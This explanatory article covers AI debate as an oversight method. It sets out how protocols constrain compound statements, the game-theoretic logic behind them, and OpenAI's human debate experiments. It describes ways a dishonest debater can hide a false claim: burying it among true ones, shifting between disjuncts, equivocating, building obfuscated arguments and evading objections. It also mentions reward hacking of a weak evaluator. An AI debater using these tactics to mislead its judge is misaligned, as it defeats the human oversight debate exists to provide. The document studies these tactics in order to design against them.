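# How debate protocols constrain compound and multi-claim statements by AI debaters

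## AI debate and the problem of compound statements

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The company's explanation for the public, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know much less than the witnesses but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

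A debater's statement typically combines several claims, and the judge can miss a false one among the true ones. Researchers have added several rules to debate to prevent this.

### The debate game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Irving and his co-authors illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

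The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. The complete case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to read, and a debate follows a single path down it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong, because a strong opponent would have raised a better objection if one existed. The method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as a question for experiment.

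Later versions usually give the debaters different jobs: Alice proposes an answer and defends it, and Bob challenges it.

AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question in turn and settle it by majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, which aims to help a weaker party supervise a stronger one.

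### Debate as a training method

Developers often train a model by rewarding the outputs that an evaluator approves of. This goes wrong when the evaluator cannot tell good work from bad. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers based on how good they look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers.

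The corresponding failure in AI systems is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the evaluator's systematic errors, so that its reward rises while its work gets worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this when they trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only source of reward. In their debate version, the model being trained plays both sides, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The weaker model reads both and votes several times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, Bob's is the remainder, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards outputs that received more reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the weaker model's approval alone and training on the known right answers.

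Debate is meant to train the model, and a single transcript matters little. Beth Barnes, who led the OpenAI experiments, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that one side's win is evidence for its answer only if the other side raised the relevant criticisms. The hope is that a model trained long enough to win debates will give correct answers. Users could then take its opening answer without running a debate.

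*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on debate training to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that good play implies the agent is mostly honest, that this honesty lasts through deployment, and that the setting tolerates some errors. Compound statements threaten the second condition, because if a debater can win by hiding a false claim in a long statement, good play doesn't imply honesty.

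Whether that tactic works depends on the protocol, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes as the rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. In the protocol that Barnes and colleagues settled on in 2019, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters including the position itself. The opponent may object to particular claims or to the way they fit together. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, a step known as recursion, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In theory, with suitable rules and ideal players, a judge can settle questions much harder than any the judge could answer alone.

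### Statements made of several claims

Suppose Alice defends the claim "You can go to Alaska in June" by saying that the fare is within your budget, the lodge has a free room, and your employer will give you leave. These three reasons, joined by "and", form a conjunction. A conjunction is true only if all its parts are true, so this one is false if the lodge is full.

Alice could protect herself by saying that either the lodge or the campsite has space. This is a disjunction, a statement joined by "or". It is true if at least one of its parts is true, so Bob has to show that both places are full to refute it. Alice could also say "If you book today, the fare is within your budget". In elementary logic, this conditional is false only if you book today and the fare is still too high, so Bob cannot refute it if you don't book today.

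The three reasons are subclaims of the claim about Alaska. A decomposition consists of the subclaims and a rule for determining from their truth values whether the larger claim is true. In the notation of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks a claim *x* into subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ and assigns each a value *z*ᵢ, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. A simple procedure called the aggregator then computes the value of *x* from these values. For a conjunction, it returns 1 only if every *z*ᵢ is 1.

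Other aggregators are possible. In an example from the same paper, a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. The choice of aggregator affects how many errors an argument can tolerate. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, she still has a majority after sixteen of them turn out to be wrong, whereas if she says 50, a single error defeats her claim.

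Alice's case for Alaska also relies on a claim she never states, that budget, room and leave are enough for the trip. They are enough only if nothing else prevents it. If the traveller has just had surgery, for example, all three subclaims could be true and the conclusion false. Every argument includes a claim of this kind, that its subclaims, if true, support its conclusion.

When people leave a premise unstated, it is usually because the premise is obvious. W. W. Norton's logic textbook *Implicit Premises* gives the example of saying that Sally can't come hiking because she has a broken leg, without adding that people with broken legs can't hike. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the general rule that licenses a step from grounds to a claim a "warrant", and *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) describes such rules as implicit in people's arguments, or at least not always explicit.

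Writing down the missing claim does not solve the problem. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid (A and B) but refuses the conclusion (Z). Achilles gets the Tortoise to accept a third premise (C), "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise then points out that accepting Z now depends on a fourth, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and by the end Achilles' notebook holds over a thousand such premises. A debate judge must therefore at some point assess the step itself instead of asking for another premise.

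Barnes and her colleagues let Bob object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to its parts. Li and colleagues have everyone agree on the aggregator before the debate starts, and they require that a person can easily verify whether correct answers to the subclaims settle the larger claim.

### How small doubts add up

If *n* independent claims each have probability *p* of being true, the probability that all are true is *p*ⁿ. For ten claims at 95% each, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred claims at 99% each, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 95% sure that all the claims are true, a judge must be about 99.5% sure of each of ten claims, or 99.95% sure of each of a hundred.

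Adding a claim with "or" makes a statement safer for the speaker, whereas adding one with "and" makes it riskier. If *n* independent claims each have probability *p* of being true, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a disjunction of ten claims at 10% each has a 65% chance of being true.

Real subclaims are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the probability that all of them are true. If ten claims are each 95% likely and are either all true or all false, the probability that all ten are true is 95%. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses an extreme case, the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery, in which exactly one of a hundred tickets wins. Each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but the claim that they will all lose is certainly false.

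Kyburg rejected the principle that someone who rationally believes each of two things may rationally believe both together. In D. C. Makinson's related preface paradox, an author has good reason to believe every sentence in a book, but also has good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. A judge who accepts each of Alice's steps and then accepts her conclusion relies on the principle that Kyburg rejected.

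The same figures also put honest debaters at a disadvantage. If Alice's argument has a hundred independent steps, all of them true, and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge is still only 37% sure that the argument has no errors. Rules that simply punish long arguments would therefore punish some correct ones.

### Four ways to hide a weak claim

A debater with a weak claim to protect has four main ways of hiding it in a compound statement:

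- Alice can place it among many sound claims, where a judge or opponent who checks only a few parts will probably miss it.
- Alice can put it behind an "or" without committing to either side, and move to the other side whenever Bob attacks one.
- Alice can rest it on a word that has one meaning when she defends the first part of the argument and another when she defends the second.
- Alice can make only true claims and arrange them so that the judge draws a false conclusion from the whole.

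An experiment in the 2018 paper shows that a lying debater can gain an advantage by not committing to a single claim. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the full image and took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but on 74.4% when the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit. The uncommitted liar was in effect asserting a disjunction of nine digits, and could shift towards whichever one best fitted the pixels already revealed. The debaters used no language and could not misreport a pixel, so these numbers do not carry over to arguments in words.

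In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that their debates between people included arguments built from true parts. One debater, Bob, had to pick one claim to dispute, but every available claim was correct. Language models are open to the same kind of persuasion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, and most accepted conclusions that truthful fragments suggested but did not establish. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

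### Bounded judges and debaters

These tactics matter mainly because real judges are bounded, meaning they have too little computation, time or knowledge to examine everything. Barnes and her colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Theorists usually model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

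The 2018 theory assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and can find a single false step in an argument of any length. In practice, debaters are limited too, so Bob may have good reason to think a conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. If one of an argument's hundred steps is false and he has time to check ten at random, he has a 10% chance of finding it.

Technical subjects put more strain on the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows neither term can still see whether the last line follows from the lines before it. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether people are good at checking the logic of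 sentences they do not understand. They also worried that a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred could easily miss a word whose meaning changes between the fifth statement and the sixtieth.

Unfamiliar concepts take many words to define, and debaters have limited space. In the OpenAI physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that 250 characters were seldom enough to define such a concept precisely, and that ordinary-looking phrases had several reasonable readings, with the outcome sometimes depending on which was used. A judge from outside the field will also find it hard to notice what a list of subclaims leaves out, or to estimate how likely each subclaim is. Small errors in those estimates matter greatly in a long conjunction. If a hundred independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%.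 At 95% each, it is about 0.6%.

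## Who chooses the part to be tested: rules for "and", "or" and "if"

A debate follows only one part of a compound statement, so the protocol must settle who picks that part. Suppose Alice says that the lodge has a free room and the fare is within your budget. Bob should pick, because Alice would pick a true part and leave a false one untested. If she says instead that the lodge or the campsite has space, she is claiming only that at least one of them does. Alice should pick in this case, because Bob could defeat a true statement by picking the lodge when only the campsite has space.

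Logicians worked out rules of this kind decades before anyone proposed AI debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Leon Henkin suggested in the late 1950s that a two-person game could give meaning to certain infinitely long sentences, and Jaakko Hintikka then applied the idea to "and", "or" and "not". Paul Lorenzen developed a separate family of games, modelled on disputes, in which one player proposes a thesis and the other attacks it.

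### Hintikka's games

Hintikka's game needs a situation, real or imagined, that settles whether each simple claim is true. One player defends the statement and the other challenges it. Alice starts as the defender. The rules, as set out by Sandu (2013), in *Games and Logic*, are these:

- For "A and B", the challenger picks A or B, and the game continues with that part alone.
- For "A or B", the defender picks.
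- For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A.
- For "every", the challenger picks an object, and the game continues with the claim about that object.
- For "some", the defender picks the object.
- At a simple claim the game stops. The defender wins if the claim is true, and the challenger wins if it is false.

"Every" and "some" work like long versions of "and" and "or". "Every ferry in June is full" is a conjunction with one part for each ferry.

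Suppose Alice says, "The lodge or the campsite has space, and not every ferry in June is full." In fact the lodge is full, the campsite has space, and of the three ferries in June only the one on the 17th has seats left. The two halves are joined by "and", so Bob picks which half to test. If he picks the accommodation, Alice must defend an "or", so she picks the part to be tested. She picks the campsite, which has space, and wins. If he picks the ferries, Alice is defending a "not", so the players swap roles. Bob must now defend "every ferry in June is full", and Alice, as the challenger, picks the ferry on the 17th. Bob then has to defend the claim that this ferry is full, which is false, so Alice wins in this case too.

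Alice therefore has a winning strategy, a complete plan that wins whatever Bob does. She names the campsite if he asks about accommodation, and the 17th if he asks about ferries. If the campsite had been full too, Bob would have had the winning strategy, which is to ask about accommodation. The statement contains five simple claims, and each play of the game ends by checking one of them.

In general, the defender has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true in the given situation. Working backwards from the end of the game shows why. At a simple claim, the facts determine the winner. One move earlier, the defender can win at an "or" if at least one option leads to a win, and at an "and" only if both do. These are also the conditions under which an "or" and an "and" are true. Because the game is finite, the same reasoning applies to every earlier position, so one of the players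 always has a winning strategy.

Alice gains nothing by regrouping her statement. "The lodge has space, or the campsite has space and you own a tent" is logically equivalent to "The lodge or the campsite has space, and either the lodge has space or you own a tent". Alice moves first in the game for the shorter wording, and Bob moves first in the other. Sandu shows how to convert a winning strategy for one game into a winning strategy for the other. If Alice planned to defend the lodge in the first game, she names the lodge in the second, whichever half Bob picks. If she planned to defend the campsite and the tent, she names the campsite when Bob picks the half that mentions it, and the tent when he picks the other half.

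Logicians mostly treated the challenger as a metaphor. Hintikka described him as a hostile Nature who can never be relied on to present the object one is looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and games finds this story unconvincing because Nature's motives are irrelevant. In AI debate, the challenger is a real opponent trained to win, and if it plays well, Alice can count on winning only when her statement is true.

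### Denying an "or"

An "or" is more work for Bob to refute than an "and", because he must be ready to refute every part.

Suppose Bob says, "It is not true that the lodge, the campsite or the hostel has space." He is defending a "not", so the players swap roles. Alice now defends an "or" and may pick any of the three places. If Bob had said, "The lodge is full, the campsite is full and the hostel is full", Alice would have had the same three options as the challenger of an "and". The two statements are equivalent by one of De Morgan's laws of logic.

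Alice can therefore create work for Bob by adding alternatives. Each one takes her a few words and, if Bob flatly denies the whole statement, gives him one more claim that he may have to defend. Requiring Alice to name the alternative she is relying on removes most of that work.

### "If A then B" and Lorenzen's dialogues

Hintikka's games need no separate rule for "if". The statement "If you book today, the fare is within your budget" is equivalent to "You are not booking today, or the fare is within your budget", and Alice picks which side of this "or" to defend.

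Under Lorenzen's rule for "if", Bob challenges "If A then B" by stating A, and Alice defends it by stating B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and games compares this to an oral examination in which the examiner offers to assume A and asks the student to get from there to B. A is then Bob's own statement, so if it is compound, Alice may question him about its parts before she states B.

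The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) works through a dialogue about a statement of the form "If P and Q, then P". Suppose Alice's thesis is "If the lodge has a room and the fare is within your budget, then the lodge has a room". Bob challenges it by stating that the lodge has a room and the fare is within your budget. His statement is a conjunction, so Alice may ask for either part, and she asks for the first. Bob must then state that the lodge has a room. Alice repeats his statement as her defence, and Bob loses because he has no move left.

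In Lorenzen's dialogues the proponent, here Alice, may state a simple claim only if the opponent, Bob, has already stated it, and a player who has no permitted move loses. Whether the lodge has a room doesn't affect the result, so neither player checked. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her thesis is logically valid, meaning that its form alone makes it true in every situation. She can never win a dialogue with the simple thesis "The lodge has a room", because Bob has not stated it first, whereas in Hintikka's game she wins with it whenever it is true.

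*Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics* (Saarinen, 1981) compares the strategies needed to defend a valid statement in Hintikka's games and Lorenzen's dialogues. In the games, the defender needs a winning strategy for each situation and may use a different one each time, while in the dialogues she needs one strategy that works for all of them. Saarinen concludes that Lorenzen's method is best seen as a way of proving things, with no link to the world outside language.

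An AI debate has to test both facts and inferences. Hintikka's game suits a factual question, such as whether the lodge has a room, because the game ends where the judge can look up the answer. Lorenzen's question is closer to asking whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it. Most everyday arguments fall between these two cases. For example, the step from budget, room and leave to "You can go to Alaska" isn't valid by its form, so Alice needs further facts as well as what Bob has granted.

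### Changing sides

In Hintikka's game, Alice picks a side of an "or" only once. The side she picks replaces the whole statement, and, as Saarinen points out, the statement under discussion only gets shorter, so the game cannot come back to the "or". In Lorenzen's dialogues, earlier statements stay in play, so the rules must settle whether Alice may go back to an old challenge and answer it differently.

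Suppose Alice's thesis is "The lodge has a free room or it does not". Bob asks which. Alice can't say that it has one, because Bob hasn't said so, so she answers that it does not. Bob challenges this by stating that the lodge has a free room. Under Lorenzen's rules, Alice can't defend a "not" against a challenge, and Bob's statement is too simple for her to question.

What happens next depends on the rule for reopening a choice:

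- Under a rule called Last Duty First, a player may answer each challenge only once, and may answer only the latest challenge still open. Alice has no move, and she loses.
- Under the classical rule, she may answer an old challenge again, up to a limit that she set at the start. She goes back to Bob's first question. Bob has by now said that the lodge has a free room, so she may say it too, and she wins.

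The strict rule gives intuitionistic logic, in which a person may assert "A or B" only if they have grounds for A or grounds for B. The liberal rule gives classical logic, in which "A or not A" is always true.

Alice's change of sides does no harm here, because her thesis is true whatever the facts are. In a debate about facts, changing sides can also protect a false statement. Suppose she says that one of ten lodgings has space, when all ten are full. If she may move to another lodging whenever Bob refutes one, he has to refute all ten. If Bob were perfect, he would do so, and the liberal rule would only make the debate longer. But if he has a 90% chance of refuting each false claim, independently of the others, his chance of refuting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If Alice has to commit to one lodging at the start, his chance of refuting her claim is 90%.

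An honest debater can also lose if she has to commit to one part. Alice may know that one of two hotels has a free room, but not which one. Her statement "One of these two hotels has a room" is true, but if she must name the hotel, she can only guess. A better protocol would let her defend the statement by giving her reason for it, for example that the booking agency has one room left and works only with those two hotels. Bob could then challenge that reason.

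Irving and colleagues chose the strict rule for the 2018 version of debate, under which a debater who switches arguments concedes. If Alice says "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", Alice may not reply "Wait, no... Hawaii!", because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They apply the same principle to a debate about a long proof, where the debater who attacks the proof has to name its first mistake and cannot then reject one earlier line after another.

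The experiment with handwritten digits, in which the liar did worse when it had to commit in advance to a false digit, also had a version that revealed four pixels instead of six. The honest debater won 85.2% of these games against a committed liar and 59.7% against an uncommitted one. When the honest debater also had to move first, it won only 51.0% against the uncommitted liar. The committed liar's results assume a good choice of digit, because the researchers played out all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded.

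The liar's freedom to adapt explains only part of the difference. When the liar had committed to a digit, the judge compared only the two digits that the debaters had named. Without that commitment, the judge chose among all ten, so the liar could also win if the judge simply made a mistake.

### Why a judge can check only the last claim

The main theoretical result in the 2018 paper rests on the same alternation of choices. Write *H* for the judge, a procedure that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Suppose Alice makes one statement, *x*, and Bob makes one reply, *y*. Alice has a winning strategy if there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. In symbols, this is

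∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The sign ∃ ("there is") marks a choice by Alice, and ∀ ("for every") marks a choice by Bob, as in Hintikka's rules for "some" and "every". A longer debate has more alternating signs.

The judge has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also answer the questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Each further turn extends the range of questions the judge can answer. With a polynomial number of turns, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One such problem is finding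 perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes one line, because earlier work had shown that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a series of choices.

That fact is closely tied to the theory of alternating computation, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer set out in full in *Alternation* (1981). They described an abstract computer that splits into branches as it runs. At an "or" step it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at an "and" step it accepts only if all of them do. They also gave it "not" steps, then proved that it could do without them and use no more time or memory. The machine only has to keep track of whether it has passed an odd number of negations. While the number is odd, it swaps "and" with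 "or" and acceptance with rejection, in line with De Morgan's laws.

Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. For one direction of the proof, an ordinary computer can check whether the branching machine accepts by going through its tree one path at a time. The computer stores only its place in the tree, so it needs only a modest amount of memory.

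The argument in the other direction works like a debate. Suppose each state of a computation can be written in *S* symbols, and Alice claims that the computation gets from its starting state to a certain result. With *c* different symbols, there are at most *c*<sup>*S*</sup> states, so a computation that reaches the result can do so within that many steps. Alice writes down the state at the halfway point. Her claim is now a conjunction: the computation gets from the start to the midpoint, and from the midpoint to the result. Bob picks the half to be tested, Alice gives its midpoint, and they repeat this until a single step remains, which the judge checks. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so the number of rounds grows only in proportion to *S*. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps (more than 10³⁰) needs a hundred rounds.

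Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes in a range. In a small case, Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
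| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

In each round the judge checks that the two smaller counts add up to the disputed one. At the end the judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. Alice could not avoid this because her two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false. For all numbers of up to a hundred binary digits, the debate takes a hundred rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

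In theory, the judge does not have to remember the whole debate. The result still holds if the judge sees only a few consecutive statements at a time, provided they are not too long.

To get this compression, judges have to rule against a debater for a single flaw. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, but in AI debate it is enough to refute one of them. Irving and colleagues expected that some judges would find this unnatural. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one that proved misleading may go on believing the moving one. The rule also treats all of Alice's arguments as parts of a conjunction, even if she meant them as alternatives, each sufficient alone, so she does better to give only the argument she can defend best.

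### When Bob cannot pick the false part

The guarantee fails if a misleading whole has no false part. Irving and colleagues found such a case in simulations that involve chance. Suppose Alice presents a run of a hundred coin tosses as typical, and all hundred come up heads. The chance of that run is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but each toss is plausible, so Bob finds nothing to refute whichever toss he picks. He might instead point to a statistic whose value would be unusual for a typical run, such as the share of heads. The researchers doubted that such a statistic always exists, and they left open how to debate such simulations.

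More often, one part is false and Bob doesn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dialogical logic gives the example of a thesis of the form "P, and if P then P". Bob can beat it by asking for the first part, which Alice may not state because Bob hasn't stated it first. If he asks for the second part, he has to grant P, Alice repeats it, and she wins with a thesis that isn't valid. A single win for Alice may therefore mean only that Bob chose the wrong part.

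Halving the range each round saves the judge a lot of work, but it makes the result depend on Bob choosing correctly every time. If he even once picks a range in which Alice counted the primes correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. Suppose he recognises the false half with a probability of 90% in each round, independently of the other rounds. Over a hundred rounds, his chance of following the error to the end is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

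The game of matching pennies is a simple model of a player who must choose without the information that matters. Alice secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and Bob, who can't see it, turns a coin of his own. He wins if the two match. Sandu explains that neither player has a winning strategy. The proof that one player always has one applies only when both can see everything that has happened so far. Now suppose Alice asserts two claims, one of them false, and Bob can't tell which. If both choose at random, each wins half the time. Alice's statement is false, but Bob has no sure way to win, so the link between truth and winning strategies, on which the whole method relies, no longer holds.

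Unlike in matching pennies, Bob can see every statement in a debate, but he lacks the computing power to work out which one is false. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that limited computation makes debate somewhat like a game with hidden information, and they suggest two remedies. One is to use the same model for both debaters, so that Alice is never much stronger than Bob. The other is to let each debater read the other's activations, the numbers inside the network, from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Reading Alice's activations can help Bob find the false part only if they contain that information, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is.

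## Challenging claims one at a time and staying on the disputed one

Letting Bob pick a weak claim to challenge does not help him if Alice can change the subject. OpenAI's researchers saw this problem in 2019, when they had people play the debaters, and most of their later rules were meant to keep the debate on the disputed claim.

### Evasion in free text

At first, Barnes and colleagues imposed hardly any structure on their debates. One person defended the right answer and another a wrong one, in alternating statements of up to 350 characters. Workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk then read the transcript and chose an answer. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which might argue for either answer. But the workers tended to hurry, so the researchers switched to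 better judges who could question the debaters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections a debater had dealt with. In many debates, both people ended up repeating their best points in slightly different words.

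Closer reading would not have solved this. Barnes explained the difficulty to Filan (2021) with the example of a layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other's argument has a flaw. The layperson cannot tell which alleged flaw to look into, but the physicists can, so it makes sense for the rules to let them decide where the debate goes.

A dishonest debater could also gain an advantage by choosing how to set up the problem. Some broke the question down in a misleading way, then reached the wrong answer using only true claims. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such an argument than when they presented their own. The researchers also worried that speaking first or last could give a debater an advantage. They therefore had each debater make a case and attack the other's, with both moving simultaneously.

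### The rules of a round

In the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020, one debater defends a claim in each round and the other defends an objection to it. A round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims for their side. The argument and the position it supports must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters altogether. An objection may concern a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
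3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. A depth limit, set in advance, caps the number of rounds.
5. When the debate reaches the depth limit, or no challenged objections are left, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

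The judge must decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. The judge uses earlier rounds only to understand what the words in the last round mean. Instead of making an argument, a debater may quote an answer from cross-examination, in which the debater questions a copy of the opponent given only the debate up to an earlier point.

These limits keep the judge's reading to at most 1,000 characters a round, covering two arguments and two sets of objections, or 5,000 characters over five rounds. If every claim rests on four others, the fifth round reaches a level of the argument with 4⁵ = 1,024 claims.

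The judge must still be able to decide the last claim. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debates between language models with advice from a single model. Debate did better specifically when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The 2020 rules did not settle who picks the objection for the next round. In the tests, the researchers let the dishonest debater pick, as a precaution. In theory this should not hurt an honest debater, who is in the right whether the dishonest debater picks a sound objection to a false argument or an unsound objection to a true one. In practice the dishonest debater will pick whichever point is hardest to explain in 250 characters.

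### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about prime numbers. Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob objects that there are eight. Bob is right (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The next round is about the primes up to 10. Alice counts five, and Bob counts four. The last round is about the primes between 5 and 10, where Alice says there are two and Bob says there is one.

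The winner of this round depends on whether "between" includes 5. If it does, Alice is right that the second range contains two primes, 5 and 7. But her total of five primes up to 10 then counts 5 twice, because she adds these two to the three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5). If "between" excludes 5, her ranges no longer overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7.

Alice's claim is false on one reading, and on the other her claims do not add up to her total. Bob asks her under cross-examination which she means. She says that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10, so he attacks the claim that there are two primes in that range. If she had included 5, he would have objected to the structure of her argument instead. He needs both kinds of objection. If the rules let him attack only single claims, he would have no objection to make whenever Alice chose the reading on which every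 claim is true.

### The tests with people

Barnes and colleagues took most of their test questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. They also wanted the debaters to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies didn't meet this requirement because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters or researchers could easily find a convincing explanation for it.

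The researchers set a high target of 90% correct answers within ten minutes because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. Such a target was also quicker to check than a small statistical improvement over a baseline. They expected debate to work for formal mathematics, where theory supported it, and were more interested in less exact reasoning.

Most of the early debates took place within the team, and Barnes played both sides in at least one. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the liar against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. If the first few volunteers found no weakness in the rules, the team planned to recruit more or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

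Barnes and Christiano accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly, which kept out careless readers. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which kept out people who might already know the answer. Because some of the debated physics problems were ambiguous, the debaters could ask a neutral person who did not see the debate what the question meant.

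The 2020 write-ups give no accuracy figures for the structured debates, so it is not clear how close the judges came to 90%. In December, Barnes and Christiano reported that structure had fixed the problem of evasion, but that liars could often build arguments whose error neither side could locate. They had no remedy for such arguments. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, which consisted largely of trying out rules and changing them when someone found a way to cheat. This is a good way to find bad rules, since one reliable trick is enough to discredit a rule, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting the rules that survive, because a later player may be better at lying.

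### Whether the parts support the whole

If Bob must choose one claim to dispute in the next round, he loses whichever he picks when all of Alice's claims are true. For example, her claims about budget, room and leave may all be true even if the traveller has just had surgery.

In their December update, Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? They called a debate about this question a "meta-debate". Bob can accept all three of Alice's claims, choose the added question for the next round, and bring up the surgery there. The February rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure, but the added question gives them a place in every round.

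Alice will answer with further claims, such as that the operation was minor and the doctor allows flying. These come with the same added question, so in principle the debate could continue without end, like Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, in which every inference needs another premise. The depth limit prevents this. In the last round the judge must decide without further help whether the claims support the answer, so before then the debaters must reduce the dispute to a step the judge can assess.

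The same update changed the rules so that both debaters answer a question and the judge decides which answer is better. Under the older rules, the debaters argued over whether claims were true, but some claims are hard to call true or false. France has no king, so "The king of France is bald" seems wrong, but so does the reply that he has hair. Bertrand Russell analysed the sentence as a hidden conjunction, which says that there is a king of France and that he is bald. Under the new rules, Bob can reply that France has no king.

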